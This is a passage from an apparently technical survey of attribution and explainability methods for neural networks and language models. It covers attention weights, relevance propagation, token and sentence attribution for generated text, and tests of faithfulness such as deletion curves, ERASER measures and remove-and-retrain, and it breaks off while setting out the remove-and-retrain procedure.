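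Every convolutional layer combines neighbouring positions, so after many layers a value in one square depends on pixels well outside it. In ResNet-50, the totals from step 3, before negative ones become zero, add up to the class score apart from a constant, because the network averages its final maps and applies a single linear layer. These totals divide the score exactly among grid positions, but not among the pixels beneath them.

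In networks that process the final maps in more complicated ways, the averaging in step 2 can lose information. If a pattern raises a class's score on the left of an image and lowers it equally on the right, the gradients for its map average to zero and the map gets zero weight. Grad-CAM also often highlights only one of several similar objects in a picture.

### Attention weights

Transformers, the networks behind current language models, pass information between tokens through attention. In each attention head, every token has a query, a key and a value, all of which are lists of numbers. The head compares each token's query with the keys of the tokens it can draw on, and turns the results into weights:

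A = softmax(QKᵀ/√d).

Q and K contain the queries and keys, d is the length of a key, and softmax converts each row into positive numbers that sum to 1. The head's output for token i is Σⱼ Aᵢⱼvⱼ, a weighted average of the values vⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ is the weight of token j.

Reading attention weights takes one forward pass and no gradients, and a row of them looks like a heatmap. But a transformer produces many such rows. BERT-base, an early language model often fine-tuned as a classifier, has 12 layers with 12 heads each, so it produces 144 tables of weights for each input.

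Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, challenged the use of attention weights as explanations. They mostly tested models with a single attention layer on top of a recurrent network, an older design that reads text word by word. They reasoned that if the weights explained the output, they should agree with other measures of importance, and very different weights should lead to different outputs.

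Attention agreed only weakly with both measures. Its average rank correlation with gradients ranged from 0.08 to 0.47, depending on the dataset and class, and with leave-one-out from 0.05 to 0.44. Gradients and leave-one-out generally agreed much better with each other. In a simpler network that processed each word separately before averaging, the correlation between attention and gradients rose to between 0.48 and 0.84. The difference is probably because a recurrent network mixes words together before it applies attention. A high weight at the position of "waste" therefore applies to a summary of much of the review, even though the heatmap colours only that word.

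Jain and Wallace then changed the attention weights while keeping the rest of the network fixed. In a negative film review, the original weights emphasised "waste". Replacing them with weights that emphasised "was" left the output at 0.01, and randomly shuffling the weights typically changed it by only 0.006. Similar substitutes existed for many other texts. Discharge summaries of patients with diabetes were an exception, probably because a few words strongly indicate the diagnosis.

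Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, accepted the correlation results but objected to the substitute weights. A trained network computes its attention weights with parameters learned together with the rest of the network, whereas Jain and Wallace had chosen new weights separately for each text, and no actual model had produced them. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that attention can provide *an* explanation even if it isn't the only one. Film reviews in their data average 179 tokens, and the model produces just one output for each review, so it is unsurprising that many sets of weights lead to the same result.

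Their experiments support parts of both positions. On two news datasets, networks that gave all words equal weight did almost as well as the originals, so attention could explain little there. On the diabetes data, equal weights lowered the F1 score, a measure of accuracy, from 0.775 to 0.706. Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave the original network's learned weights to a simple network that looked at each word without context. Its F1 score on the diabetes data was 0.753 with those weights, 0.699 with weights it learned itself and 0.404 with equal weights, so the original weights had evidently picked out informative words.

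Wiegreffe and Pinter also trained complete models to imitate the original outputs with attention as different as possible. They found such models for all four datasets they tried, although the attention weights usually could not differ as much as Jain and Wallace's substitutes without affecting the outputs. On film reviews, one model matched the original's accuracy, and its outputs differed by 0.014 on average. In the simple network, attention weights from these models usually worked much worse than the original weights. Wiegreffe and Pinter concluded that attention had learned something meaningful, but that their results should give pause to anyone seeking "one true, faithful interpretation" in it.

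This defence matters less for a clinician who wants to know which words affected a triage score. Weights that help another network classify texts carry information about which words are useful in general, but they do not show how much each word contributed to this output. *The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) asks why anyone who wants to know that should prefer attention to the methods designed to measure it.

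Later work on language models added a stronger reason for doubt. *Attention Sink in Transformers* (2026), a survey, describes how tokens with little content receive extremely high attention, including the start-of-text marker and punctuation in language models and background patches in image models. An attention head outputs a weighted average of value vectors, so a token with a large weight and a tiny value vector adds little. If the start marker has a weight of 0.9 and a value vector of length 0.1, it adds a vector of length 0.09. The word "fever", with a weight of 0.1 and a value vector of length 5, adds one of length 0.5.

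*Contribution Weights* (2026) reports this pattern for the first token. It also finds that, when the researchers intervene on the model, a measure based on what tokens add to the output identifies critical tokens better than attention does. *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models* (2026) removed single heads from three language models. Removing heads that concentrate on the start marker had minimal effect on the models' accuracy on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test. These heads may still be useful, because another head could compensate for the missing one, and *Contribution Weights* presents evidence that these tokens actively suppress unwanted information.

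Attention is still useful as an ingredient in other explanation methods or as a source of hypotheses. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers*, Eggen, Lysnæs-Larsen and Strümke (2025) multiply each attention weight by the gradient of the class score with respect to it, keep the positive part, average over heads and layers, and use Shapley values to turn the result into token scores. They warn that these scores are faithful to the simplified game built from attention, and describe the model only as well as that game does. *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention* (2026) treats attention patterns as plausible hypotheses that require causal tests. Recent evidence favours Jain and Wallace on the narrower question of whether attention ranks tokens by their effect on an output.

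### Relevance propagation in transformers

Attention rollout is meant to track attention through the whole network. Sarpong and Commey define it as the product of (A + I)/2 over all layers, where A is a layer's attention matrix and the identity matrix I represents the information that each token carries forward unchanged. It leaves out the values and the other computations in each layer. Arras and colleagues add that such methods usually aren't tied to a particular output, so a triage note would get the same rollout heatmap for level 2 as for level 3.

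LRP includes the missing parts, but it needs a rule for attention because attention multiplies weights by values. CP-LRP treats the attention weights as constants and sends all relevance through the values. AttnLRP splits the relevance equally between the weights and the values, then carries the weights' share back to the queries and keys.

*When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (You, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows a problem with equal division. The product 2 × 3 × 4 is 24 however a program groups the factors, but the grouping changes how much relevance each factor receives. If the program computes (2 × 3) × 4, the 4 receives 12 and the 2 and 3 receive 6 each. If it computes 2 × (3 × 4), the 2 receives 12 and the 3 and 4 receive 6 each. The table also includes the scores from other methods, with a baseline of 0.

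| Method | Score of 2 | Score of 3 | Score of 4 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal division, (2 × 3) × 4 | 6 | 6 | 12 | 24 |
| Equal division, 2 × (3 × 4) | 12 | 6 | 6 | 24 |
| Integrated Gradients | 8 | 8 | 8 | 24 |
| Gradient times input | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |
| Leave-one-out | 24 | 24 | 24 | 72 |

You and colleagues found the same effect in a small digit classifier with a simplified form of attention. They wrote it in two ways that gave identical outputs, and the two sets of AttnLRP scores had a correlation of only 0.79.

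On short film-review sentences classified by BERT, CP-LRP had a correlation of 0.52 with leave-one-out, compared with 0.22 for AttnLRP, 0.08 for attention rollout and −0.05 for Integrated Gradients. On full reviews, the two LRP versions had nearly equal correlations of 0.26 and 0.25. Low agreement may not be a fault, because leave-one-out misses redundant words. When You and colleagues removed words from full reviews in ranked order, both LRP rankings separated important from unimportant words better than the leave-one-out ranking did.

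Arras and colleagues used grammar as the reference. They explained why language models preferred a singular or plural verb, and checked whether the verb's subject was among the two highest-scoring tokens. The table gives the share of cases in which it was.

| Method | BERT-base | GPT-2 small | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| LRP with constant attention | 0.69 | 0.74 | 0.69 |
| AttnLRP | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
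| Gradient | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.28 |
| Gradient times input | 0.29 | 0.26 | 0.37 |
| Random scores | 0.08 | 0.28 | 0.24 |

In this test, AttnLRP beats the version with constant attention on BERT, whereas it did worse than that version in the comparison with leave-one-out. Gradient times input is no better than chance on GPT-2. Arras and colleagues cannot yet explain why the best method differs between model families. An analyst therefore can't choose a method for a new model based on how well it did on an older one. The researchers also assume that a model uses the subject to find the right verb form, although a word such as "these" can reveal it too.

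### How the families relate

For a linear model without a constant term, and with zero as the baseline, gradient times input, Integrated Gradients, LRP, leave-one-out and Shapley values all give wᵢxᵢ. Their scores differ only when the model is non-linear. *Revisiting LRP* (2025) describes LRP as a development of methods such as gradient times input, intended to avoid their numerical instability. For transformers, Arras and colleagues prove that gradient times input reproduces the LRP scores exactly if certain internal quantities are treated as constants in the backward pass.

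LIME, which never uses a gradient, also turns out to be close to Integrated Gradients for some models. Garreau and Mardaoui started from their result for linear models, in which LIME's coefficient for a superpixel is the sum of its pixels' contributions. Each pixel contributes

weight × (pixel value − replacement value).

They then approximated a smooth network by a linear one whose weights are the smooth network's average gradients along the straight line between the image and the replacement image. Each term in the sum becomes a pixel's Integrated Gradients score, so LIME's coefficient for a superpixel should be close to the total of its pixels' scores.

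They tested this by comparing the five highest-ranked superpixels from each method. They measured overlap as the number of superpixels in both lists divided by the number in either. The overlap was 0.99 for a network with one hidden layer, 0.71 for a 12-layer network and 0.35 for InceptionV3, a large image classifier. At 0.35, the lists typically shared two or three of their five superpixels. Random lists would overlap by about 0.05. The coefficients often differed considerably even when the rankings were similar.

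The relation does not hold for models whose output changes in jumps. A random forest, which combines many decision trees, has a gradient of zero almost everywhere, so every Integrated Gradients score is zero. The same is true of the shape detector that switches from 0 to 1 at a brightness threshold. LIME can still produce useful scores for both models because it compares outputs on either side of a jump.

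Where the relation holds, Integrated Gradients takes much less computation than LIME. Garreau and Mardaoui used 20 gradient computations per image, compared with 1,000 queries for LIME. But the choice of method often depends on what access an analyst has to the model.

| Method | Access needed | Typical cost |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, gradient times input | Backward pass to the input | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
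| SmoothGrad | Backward pass to the input | 1 of each per noisy copy |
| Integrated Gradients | Backward pass to the input | Usually 20 to 300 of each |
| LRP | Every layer, with a rule for each type | 1 forward and 1 backward pass |
| Grad-CAM | Feature maps and their gradients | 1 forward and 1 partial backward pass |
| Attention weights | Weights of every head | 1 forward pass |
| Leave-one-out, LIME, KernelSHAP | Outputs only | Tens to thousands of queries |

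Only the methods in the last row work when an auditor can reach a model just through an API, which accepts inputs and returns outputs. The auditor could estimate a gradient by slightly changing one pixel at a time, but this would take 50,177 queries for a 224 × 224 greyscale image, and rounding in the returned scores could hide the effects. This is impossible for text, because the API accepts words, not embeddings that fall between those of actual words. The auditor could instead run Integrated Gradients or LRP on a similar model with public parameters, but the scores would then describe that model.

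## Attributing text that a language model generates

An image classifier returns one number per class, and an attribution explains one of those numbers. A language model writes a reply one token at a time. At each step, it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, selects a token and adds it to the text. A 200-token reply therefore takes 200 predictions, each of which depends on the prompt and the reply tokens before it. Before scoring the words of a prompt, an analyst has to choose a target, which is the quantity that the scores will explain.

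### Choosing the target

There are four common choices:

- The probability of one token, such as the first word of the answer.
- The probability of a whole reply. The analyst keeps the reply fixed, feeds it to the model and records the probability of each token. For a prompt x and a reply y₁, …, yₙ, log P(y | x) = Σₜ log P(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁).
- The probability of one answer relative to another.
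- The similarity in meaning between the original reply and the reply to an altered prompt. This also works when an API returns text without probabilities.

Suppose a nurse types "Answer in French. Fever and stiff neck. Urgent?" and the model replies "Oui". The probabilities might be:

| Prompt | "Oui" | "Non" |
|---|---|---|
| Intact | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Without "Answer in French" | 0.009 | 0.0009 |
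| Without "stiff neck" | 0.33 | 0.66 |

If the target is the log-probability of "Oui", leave-one-out gives the language instruction a score of ln(0.90/0.009), or 4.6, and "stiff neck" only 1.0. If the target is the log of the ratio of the probability of "Oui" to that of "Non", the instruction scores 0, because the ratio is 10 to 1 with or without it, and "stiff neck" scores ln(10) − ln(0.5), or 3.0. Both sets of scores are correct, but the first explains why the model wrote "Oui" in particular, and the second explains why it preferred yes to no, which is what the nurse wants to know. Comparing the meanings of the outputs would also give the instruction a low score, since "Yes" means the same as "Oui".

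### One token: HETA

Pramanik, Bastian and colleagues (2026), in *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)*, explain one generated token at a time. Their method, published in April 2026, is a response to the weakness of gradient times input, which can be zero even where a larger change to the input would matter. The score of token i is

Mᵢ × (βSᵢ + γIᵢ),

with β and γ both set to 0.5.

- Mᵢ is a gate based on attention. It is the share of attention flow that reaches the target position from token i, weighted by the size of the token's value vectors.
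- Sᵢ measures curvature, or how quickly the gradient changes as the token's embedding changes. The full table of second derivatives, called the Hessian, is too large to compute, so the method estimates Sᵢ with random vectors.
- Iᵢ is the KL divergence between the model's predictions for the target position with and without the token.

Because the gate multiplies everything else, a token with a small gate can score low even when masking it has a large effect. A token with a gate of 0.20, curvature of 0.6 and a masking effect of 1 scores 0.16, while a token with the same curvature, a masking effect of 5 and a gate of 0.02 scores only 0.056. No score can be negative, so the scores don't show the direction of a word's influence. Curvature can also miss influence that the gradient misses. For the function f(x) = 1 − ReLU(1 − x) at x = 2, the gradient and the second derivative are both zero, and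 only masking would detect the influence.

Pramanik and colleagues tested HETA on four models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. The size of its lead over other methods depends heavily on the measure. With the six-billion-parameter GPT-J on one dataset, HETA scored 10.3 on Soft-NC, an existing measure of how far perturbing words according to their attribution scores shifts predictions, while the best of nine rivals scored 2.05. On a more traditional deletion measure with the same model and dataset, HETA scored 0.60 and GiLOT, an earlier method, scored 0.59.

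The HETA paper also includes its own test, built from 2,000 paragraphs. Each paragraph joins part of a story to a science passage that answers a question, and GPT-4o and GPT-5 marked the words needed for the answer. The measure is the total attribution score on those words minus the total on the story. Since the scores for each paragraph sum to 1, the result cannot exceed 1. The published values for HETA range from 4.25 to 5.10, so they cannot come from the published formula.

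The reported running time is also puzzling. For 1,000 inputs of 2,048 tokens, GPT-J took about 20 minutes on one A100 GPU, or about 10 with approximations. But masking every token separately requires about two million runs of the model. Finishing them in 20 minutes would take more than 1,600 runs a second, far more than one A100 can do with a model of that size.

### A whole reply: probabilistic attribution

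Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, take a whole fixed reply as the target. In their method, from May 2026, the score of prompt token i is

Aᵢ = log [P(reply | prompt) / P(reply | prompt with token i unknown)].

To treat a token as unknown, the method tries every token in the vocabulary at that position and averages the resulting probabilities of the reply. It weights each candidate by the model's estimate of how well it fits the words before and after it. This is conditional replacement, with the language model supplying the distribution.

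Suppose only "stiff" and "sore" could come before "neck", and the reply has probability 0.6 with "stiff" and 0.2 with "sore". If both words fit the rest of the prompt equally well, the reply's average probability is 0.4 and "stiff" scores ln(0.6/0.4), or 0.41. If the rest of the prompt makes "stiff" 99% certain, the average is 0.596 and the score drops to 0.007. As with the snow around the husky, a word that is predictable from its context scores close to zero, even if the model relies on it.

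A negative score means that the reply would be more probable, on average, with other words in that position. One prompt contained a passage giving 1997 as the launch year of the Cassini space probe, followed by a question about that year. Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct answered correctly but then began to describe the grammar of the sentence. Its tokenizer had split the label "Passage" in two, and the second piece, "age", scored below zero. The model favoured "entence" there, which would make the label "Sentence". When Shilpika and colleagues made that change, the reply became more coherent. The scores therefore helped improve the prompt, but because they were computed for the whole reply, they explain the digression about grammar as well as the date.

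The method has no settings to tune, but it takes a lot of computation. A 30-token prompt and a 50,000-token vocabulary give 1.5 million versions of the prompt to evaluate. Shilpika and colleagues suggest trying only the most probable replacements in future. The method also needs the model's probabilities for the prompt and the reply, which are easy to get from a model that runs locally. Shilpika and colleagues tested the method on seven prompts and eight models, all with fewer than two billion parameters. In their own comparison with five other methods on six of the models, it usually did better or nearly as well on four existing measures, but seven prompts are too few to establish a ranking.

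### Sentences behind an API: ESCI

Rezaee, Safaei and colleagues (2026), in *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates*, deal with APIs that return only text. Their system, ESCI, dates from August 2026 and scores whole sentences of the prompt for their influence on a chosen sentence of the reply. It works as follows:

1. Collect many prompts and replies from the target model and split them into sentences.
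2. Train an energy-based model, a network that assigns a low number to prompts and replies that belong together and a high number to mismatched ones.
3. Train a second network, the interpreter, to select prompt sentences that match the chosen reply sentence and leave behind sentences that don't.
4. Run the interpreter on new prompts, without querying the target model again.

Collecting the training data took 20,000 queries. LIME used 1,000 queries for each prompt of about 15 sentences, so Rezaee and colleagues conclude that ESCI saves queries overall after 20 prompts. Compared with leave-one-out, which would need only 16 queries for such a prompt, ESCI would save queries only after 1,250 prompts, or somewhat sooner if random variation in the replies made repeated queries necessary.

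The drawback of this saving is that ESCI does not check how the model responds to a new prompt when a sentence is missing. It relies on having learned which sentences usually go with which replies, and Rezaee and colleagues describe the result as observational, not causal. If the model ignored a sentence that usually matters, ESCI would probably still credit that sentence.

To test faithfulness, they had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2-9B-It write short biographies from lists of facts. They then prompted each model with only the selected facts, and again with only the remaining facts. The gap is how well the reply to the selected facts preserves the chosen sentence, minus how well the reply to the remaining facts does. A larger gap indicates a more faithful attribution. They measured preservation in several ways, including whether another network judged that the reply entails the sentence,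 and how probable the original wording remained. The table gives the gaps for Llama.

| Facts selected by | Gap by entailment | Gap by likelihood |
|---|---|---|
| ESCI | 0.108 | 0.124 |
| LIME | 0.131 | 0.421 |
| String matching | 0.060 | 0.725 |
| Llama itself, when asked | 0.066 | −0.147 |
| Random choice | −0.244 | −0.180 |

String matching looks for facts whose words reappear in the reply and uses no information about the model. It has by far the largest gap when measured by likelihood, because a fact that contains the exact words makes those words probable. When measured by entailment, its gap is smaller than those of ESCI and LIME. As with "Oui", the choice of target changes which parts of the prompt seem to matter, and here it also changes which method seems best. Leave-one-out on sentences, which needs the model's probabilities, had a gap of 0.123 by entailment, slightly larger than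 ESCI's. Rezaee and colleagues also ran ESCI on GPT-4o mini, but they tested only plausibility, by checking whether its choices agreed with those of other language models.

### Carrying scores back through reasoning

Many models write out their reasoning before they answer. Suppose a triage note mentions a stiff neck, and the model writes "fever with a stiff neck suggests meningitis" and assigns triage level 2. If an analyst deletes "stiff neck" from the note but keeps the reasoning, the answer will hardly change, because the reasoning still contains the phrase. An attribution based only on direct effects would credit the reasoning and assign almost no importance to the note. The analyst could instead let the model write new reasoning for every altered note. This captures the whole effect of the deletion, but it takes much more computation and the reasoning differs each time.

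A cheaper approach estimates how strongly each token influences each later one and then combines these estimates. Let the strength be 0.1 from the note directly to the answer, 0.8 from the note to the reasoning, and 0.9 from the reasoning to the answer. The indirect path contributes 0.8 × 0.9 = 0.72, which raises the note's total from 0.1 to 0.82. For a whole text, a matrix W holds the direct strengths, W² covers all paths with two steps, and so on. The total is

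R = γW + γ²W² + γ³W³ + … = (I − γW)⁻¹ − I,

where I is the identity matrix and γ sets the weight of longer paths. The sum ends because no token can influence an earlier one. With γ = 0.5, the note's total would be 0.05 + 0.18 = 0.23, so the choice of γ determines how much the indirect evidence counts.

Yuan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Evidence*, use this formula in VTRACE, a method for models that answer questions about images, published in September 2026. In such models, each patch of the image becomes a token. VTRACE has three steps:

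1. For every pair of tokens, measure how well the information that the earlier token passes on through attention matches the total update the later token receives. Before comparing, subtract the average for the earlier token's type, image or text, and afterwards keep only positive contributions.
2. Add up all direct and indirect paths with the formula above.
3. Mask all image tokens, then all text tokens, then both, and use the drops in the reply's log-probability to divide the credit between image and text.

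The last step uses Shapley values with two players. If the drops are 4 for the image, 6 for the text and 8 for both, the image gets ½ × (4 + 8 − 6) = 3 and the text gets 5. VTRACE then rescales the image scores so that the image and text totals have a ratio of 3 to 5.

In one example, the relevant evidence was an officer's cap. It ranked 164th of 176 image patches by direct scores, 51st by the strongest single path, and 2nd by all paths together. The last ranking is more plausible, but only a test can show whether it is more faithful to the model's computation.

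Yuan and colleagues ran such tests on six existing benchmarks, comparing VTRACE with seven rival methods on models from the Qwen3-VL and InternVL3.5 families. They removed tokens in ranked order and measured how fast the probability of the original reply fell. For Qwen3-VL-8B on the benchmark MMStar, VTRACE scored 0.180 and the best rival scored 0.204, where lower is better. The third step gives VTRACE an advantage because it uses the same kind of masking as the test. But that step cannot change the order of patches within an image, and VTRACE also led when the researchers ranked only image patches, with 0.352 against 0.384. HETA, which Pramanik and colleagues designed for text, came last in that comparison.

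Because the tests kept the original reasoning and answer fixed, they show how much the prompt supports that text, not whether the model would reach a different answer without the cap. The direct strengths come from attention alone and omit the feed-forward layers, which process each token between attention steps. VTRACE needs only a few runs of the model, but it requires access to the model's internals and a table of all pairs of tokens, which has 100 million entries for a text of 10,000 tokens.

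### Answers from memory and damaged prompts

A model may be able to answer a question without the passage that contains the answer. Suppose the probability of "1997" is 0.98 with the passage about Cassini and 0.95 with the question alone. Deleting the passage lowers the probability by only 0.03, so leave-one-out gives the passage a score near zero. The model may not have used the passage, or it may have used it even though the date is also stored in its parameters. This is like the loan model that refuses if either of two cues is present, except that one cue is in the parameters, so deleting words can't remove it. Changing the date in the passage to 1987 would help to distinguish the two cases, because if the answer also changes to 1987, the model is using the passage.

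Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (July 2026) argue in a position paper, *From Plausible to Actionable*, that tests based on deletion are unsuitable for language models. They point to models that still predict a sentiment after every emotional word is deleted, and that answer questions without the necessary information. Unnatural text can also trigger a refusal, a missing comma can change an answer, and repeated runs can give different outputs. They are criticizing tests of explanations that models write about themselves, but researchers test attributions in the same way.

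In *Layer-wise Target Propagation*, Jantsch, Koh and colleagues (2026) introduced LTP, a method that explains the next token with one forward and one backward pass. They blanked out the words that each method ranked highest and measured how much of the correct token's probability remained in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. Lower values mean the removed words mattered more.

| Task | Random words | Integrated Gradients | LTP |
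|---|---|---|---|
| Completing a known fact | 14.2 | 9.9 | 5.8 |
| Answering from a passage | 50.6 | 17.9 | 17.7 |
| Judging a film review | 84.4 | 81.3 | 69.3 |

The results on film reviews fit the argument of Herrewijnen and colleagues. Removing the words that Integrated Gradients ranked highest had little more effect than removing random words, perhaps because reviews are repetitive or because the model made its prediction from the remaining words. With passages, deletion clearly separated informative rankings from random ones. It also did so for memorized facts, because a model needs the prompt to retrieve them, such as the word "Eiffel" to give the location of the Eiffel Tower.

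A better target can reduce some of the other problems. Suppose that deleting a phrase makes a triage model refuse nine times out of ten, so that the probability of level 2 falls from 0.6 to 0.06 and that of level 3 from 0.2 to 0.02. The log-probability of level 2 drops by 2.3, which makes the phrase look important. But level 2 is still three times as likely as level 3, so a target that compares their probabilities gives the phrase a score of 0. Such a target does not help if the deletion instead makes the model guess in a way that favours another level. Fixing the reply removes the randomness of sampling, although Shilpika and colleagues note that GPU arithmetic can still cause small differences.

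The objections therefore weaken deletion tests, and they also apply to methods that calculate scores by deletion, such as LIME. They show that deletion may fail to confirm scores from gradients or relevance propagation, not that those scores are wrong. Herrewijnen and colleagues accept that if masking the words an explanation marks as important changes nothing, this can count as evidence against the explanation.

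The model's memory limits what any attribution over a prompt can show. In the Cassini example, completeness requires the scores for the passage to sum to 0.98 − 0.95 = 0.03. The remaining 0.95 is the output for the question alone, which a heatmap of the passage doesn't display. An auditor checking whether an answer depends on a supplied document needs to see the 0.95 too.

### A model's own account of its reasons

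A model can also write an explanation of its answer. This self-explanation is more generated text, whereas an attribution is a measurement of the model. Herrewijnen and colleagues argue that the model produces the explanation by the same process as the answer, without access to a record of how it reached that answer, and that asking for an explanation can change the answer. They also cite findings that people often consider such explanations persuasive when the answer is wrong. An answer can depend on reasoning that the model writes first, but not on an explanation it writes afterwards. Self-explanations are not always worse than attributions. In the biography test, Llama's own choice of facts did worse than ESCI's by entailment, but Gemma's own choice had a gap of 0.289 by the same measure, the largest of the eight methods that used only text. By likelihood, the gap for Gemma's choice was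 0.014.

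## Testing whether attribution scores match the model's behaviour

For an ordinary trained network, there is no known correct attribution to compare scores against. If people knew how the network reached its output, they would not need the attribution. Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025) call this a paradox of evaluation in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*. Researchers therefore test scores indirectly by using them to make a prediction, for example that removing certain words will lower the output, and checking whether it is correct.

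### Deletion and insertion curves

A deletion test removes features one at a time, from highest score to lowest, and records the model's output after each removal. If the ranking is good, the output falls within the first few removals. Suppose a triage model assigns a probability of 0.90 to urgency level 2 for a note containing three cues, which two attribution methods rank differently.

| Cues removed | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
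|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ranking A | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| Ranking B | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.70 | 0.10 |

The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AOPC), which is the average drop from the original output:

AOPC = 1/(L + 1) × Σₖ [s(x) − s(x without its top k features)], for k = 0 to L.

Ranking A scores (0 + 0.40 + 0.70 + 0.80)/4, or about 0.48, and ranking B scores 0.26. Both curves end at 0.10 because no cues are left, so the scores differ only because of the order in which the cues are removed.

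*Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (Shanklin, Němeček and Biega, 2026) describes the original experiments on images, which treated squares of 9 × 9 pixels as features and replaced them with random pixel values. An insertion test instead starts from a blurred copy of the image and restores the highest-ranked pixels first, so the model's output recovers early if the ranking is good.

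A good curve shows that the top-ranked features matter jointly when they are removed in this way. It does not show that the sizes of the scores are right, because scores of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 produce the same curve as 0.9, 0.02 and 0.01. Removing features also creates inputs that are unfamiliar to the model, so missingness bias may cause part of any drop.

Other tests check the sizes of the scores. Faithfulness correlation removes random sets of features and correlates the sum of their scores with the drop in output. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the predicted and actual changes in output. Some researchers also test completeness, which requires the scores to add up to the total change in output. A method could pass this test by assigning the whole change to one randomly chosen pixel, and Sarpong and Commey point out that methods with completeness built in pass trivially.

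### Comprehensiveness and sufficiency

DeYoung, Jain and colleagues (2019), in *ERASER*, introduced two measures that are now standard for text. ERASER is a collection of seven datasets in which people marked the words or sentences that support each answer. Let m(x) be the probability of the class that the model predicts for the full text x, and let r be the words that an explanation selects. Then

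comprehensiveness = m(x) − m(x without r)

sufficiency = m(x) − m(r alone).

High comprehensiveness is good because it means the model loses confidence when the selected words are removed. Sufficiency is easy to misread because lower is better. A low score means the selected words alone preserve the output. Suppose the triage model's probability is 0.90 for the full note, 0.30 without "fever" and "breathing fast", and 0.80 for those words alone. Comprehensiveness is then 0.60 and sufficiency is 0.10.

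Comprehensiveness and sufficiency can give conflicting results for the same explanation. Suppose the lender's models refuse an applicant with high debt and a missed payment, and the explanation names only the debt. If either cue is enough for a refusal, removing the debt changes nothing and keeping only the debt preserves the refusal. Both measures are then 0, which means the explanation is perfectly sufficient but not at all comprehensive. If the model needs both cues, both measures are 1, and the explanation is fully comprehensive but not at all sufficient. Reporting both measures therefore helps to distinguish redundant evidence from evidence that works only in combination.

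DeYoung and colleagues tested full rankings by averaging each measure over the top 1, 5, 10, 20 and 50% of tokens. The table shows their results for a film review classifier.

| Source of scores | Agreement with human marking | Comprehensiveness | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 0.417 | 0.129 | 0.097 |
| Gradient | 0.385 | 0.142 | 0.112 |
| LIME | 0.280 | 0.187 | 0.093 |
| Random | 0.259 | 0.058 | 0.330 |

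LIME agreed with the human marking little more than random scores did, but it did best on both measures of faithfulness. Attention was the most plausible of the three methods and had the lowest comprehensiveness. These values mean little on their own, so they need to be compared with those for random scores. On a dataset of sentence pairs, LIME's sufficiency was 0.389, much worse than on the film reviews but better than the 0.487 for random scores.

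### Why tests choose different winners

Shanklin and colleagues constructed an example in which a different explanation of the same output scores best on each of three tests. The model has four features and, after rescaling, gives the full input a probability of 1. Removing one feature at a time lowers the probability by 0.60, 0.15, 0.10 and 0.05. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency use only the two highest-ranked features of each explanation.

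| Scores for features 1 to 4 | Top two | Infidelity (low is good) | Sufficiency (low is good) | Comprehensiveness (high is good) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.60, 0.15, 0.10, 0.05 | 1 and 2 | 0 | 0.95 | 0.70 |
| 0.10, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05 | 2 and 3 | 0.064 | 0.65 | 0.75 |
| 0.10, 0.05, 0.20, 0.15 | 3 and 4 | 0.070 | 0.70 | 0.95 |

The top row exactly predicts the effect of removing any one feature. But features 1 and 2 do almost nothing without the other two, so keeping only features 1 and 2 lowers the probability to 0.05. The model in this example isn't strange, since adding a feature never lowers its output.

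Shanklin and colleagues argue that an attribution has no single definite meaning, so they do not conclude that two of the tests are poor measures of faithfulness. A reader can take a highlighted phrase to mean that the output depends on it, that it is enough for the output, or that removing it would change the output by a certain amount. Each test checks one of these claims, so the right test depends on how people will use the explanation. A doctor who wants to know whether the urgency score would stay the same without a doubtful blood-pressure reading needs a removal test, because high sufficiency or a good insertion curve would not answer that question.

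Their argument explains why tests of different claims disagree, but tests of the same claim can also conflict when they remove features differently. *A Consistent and Efficient Evaluation Strategy for Attribution Methods* (2022) cites a comparison that found "alarmingly low agreement" among tests without retraining. A developer who is free to choose the test can therefore often find one that favours a preferred method.

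### Circular tests

In the example, leave-one-out scores did best on infidelity. The test also removed one feature at a time, so it repeated the measurement that had produced the scores, and they were certain to get a perfect result.

The choice of mask can have the same effect. Suppose an X-ray classifier outputs 0.90, and an analyst covers one of two regions with either grey or a blur.

| Region covered | Output with grey | Output with blur |
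|---|---|---|
| A | 0.40 | 0.80 |
| B | 0.70 | 0.50 |

Leave-one-out ranks region A first when it masks regions with grey, and region B first when it blurs them. In a deletion test that uses grey, the drop is 0.50 for A and 0.20 for B. In a test that uses blur, the drop is 0.10 for A and 0.40 for B. Each method does better on the test that shares its mask, and neither result shows which region is more important to the classifier in general.

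LIME may have led in ERASER partly because it computes its scores by removing words, and the measures also remove words to check those scores. Gradients and attention did not have this advantage. Cai and colleagues cite work that goes further and directly maximises the result of a deletion test. Removing features in the resulting order changes the output as much as possible, but the order does not reflect what explanations are for.

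Circularity is harmless when the test matches the user's question, such as what the model does when a region turns grey. It becomes a problem when researchers present the result as evidence that one method is more faithful than another. Testing with several replacements that none of the methods used would make the comparison fairer, although it would still favour methods based on removal over methods that measure something else.

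### Retraining after removal

In 2019, Hooker and colleagues proposed remove and retrain (ROAR) to deal with unfamiliar inputs. *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) sets out the procedure, which has four steps:

1. Compute an attribution for every image in the dataset.
2. Set the highest-scoring pixels of each image, for example the top 50%, to a fixed value.
3. Train a new network on the altered images.
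4. Measure how much its accuracy falls. A larger fall counts in favour of the attribution method.

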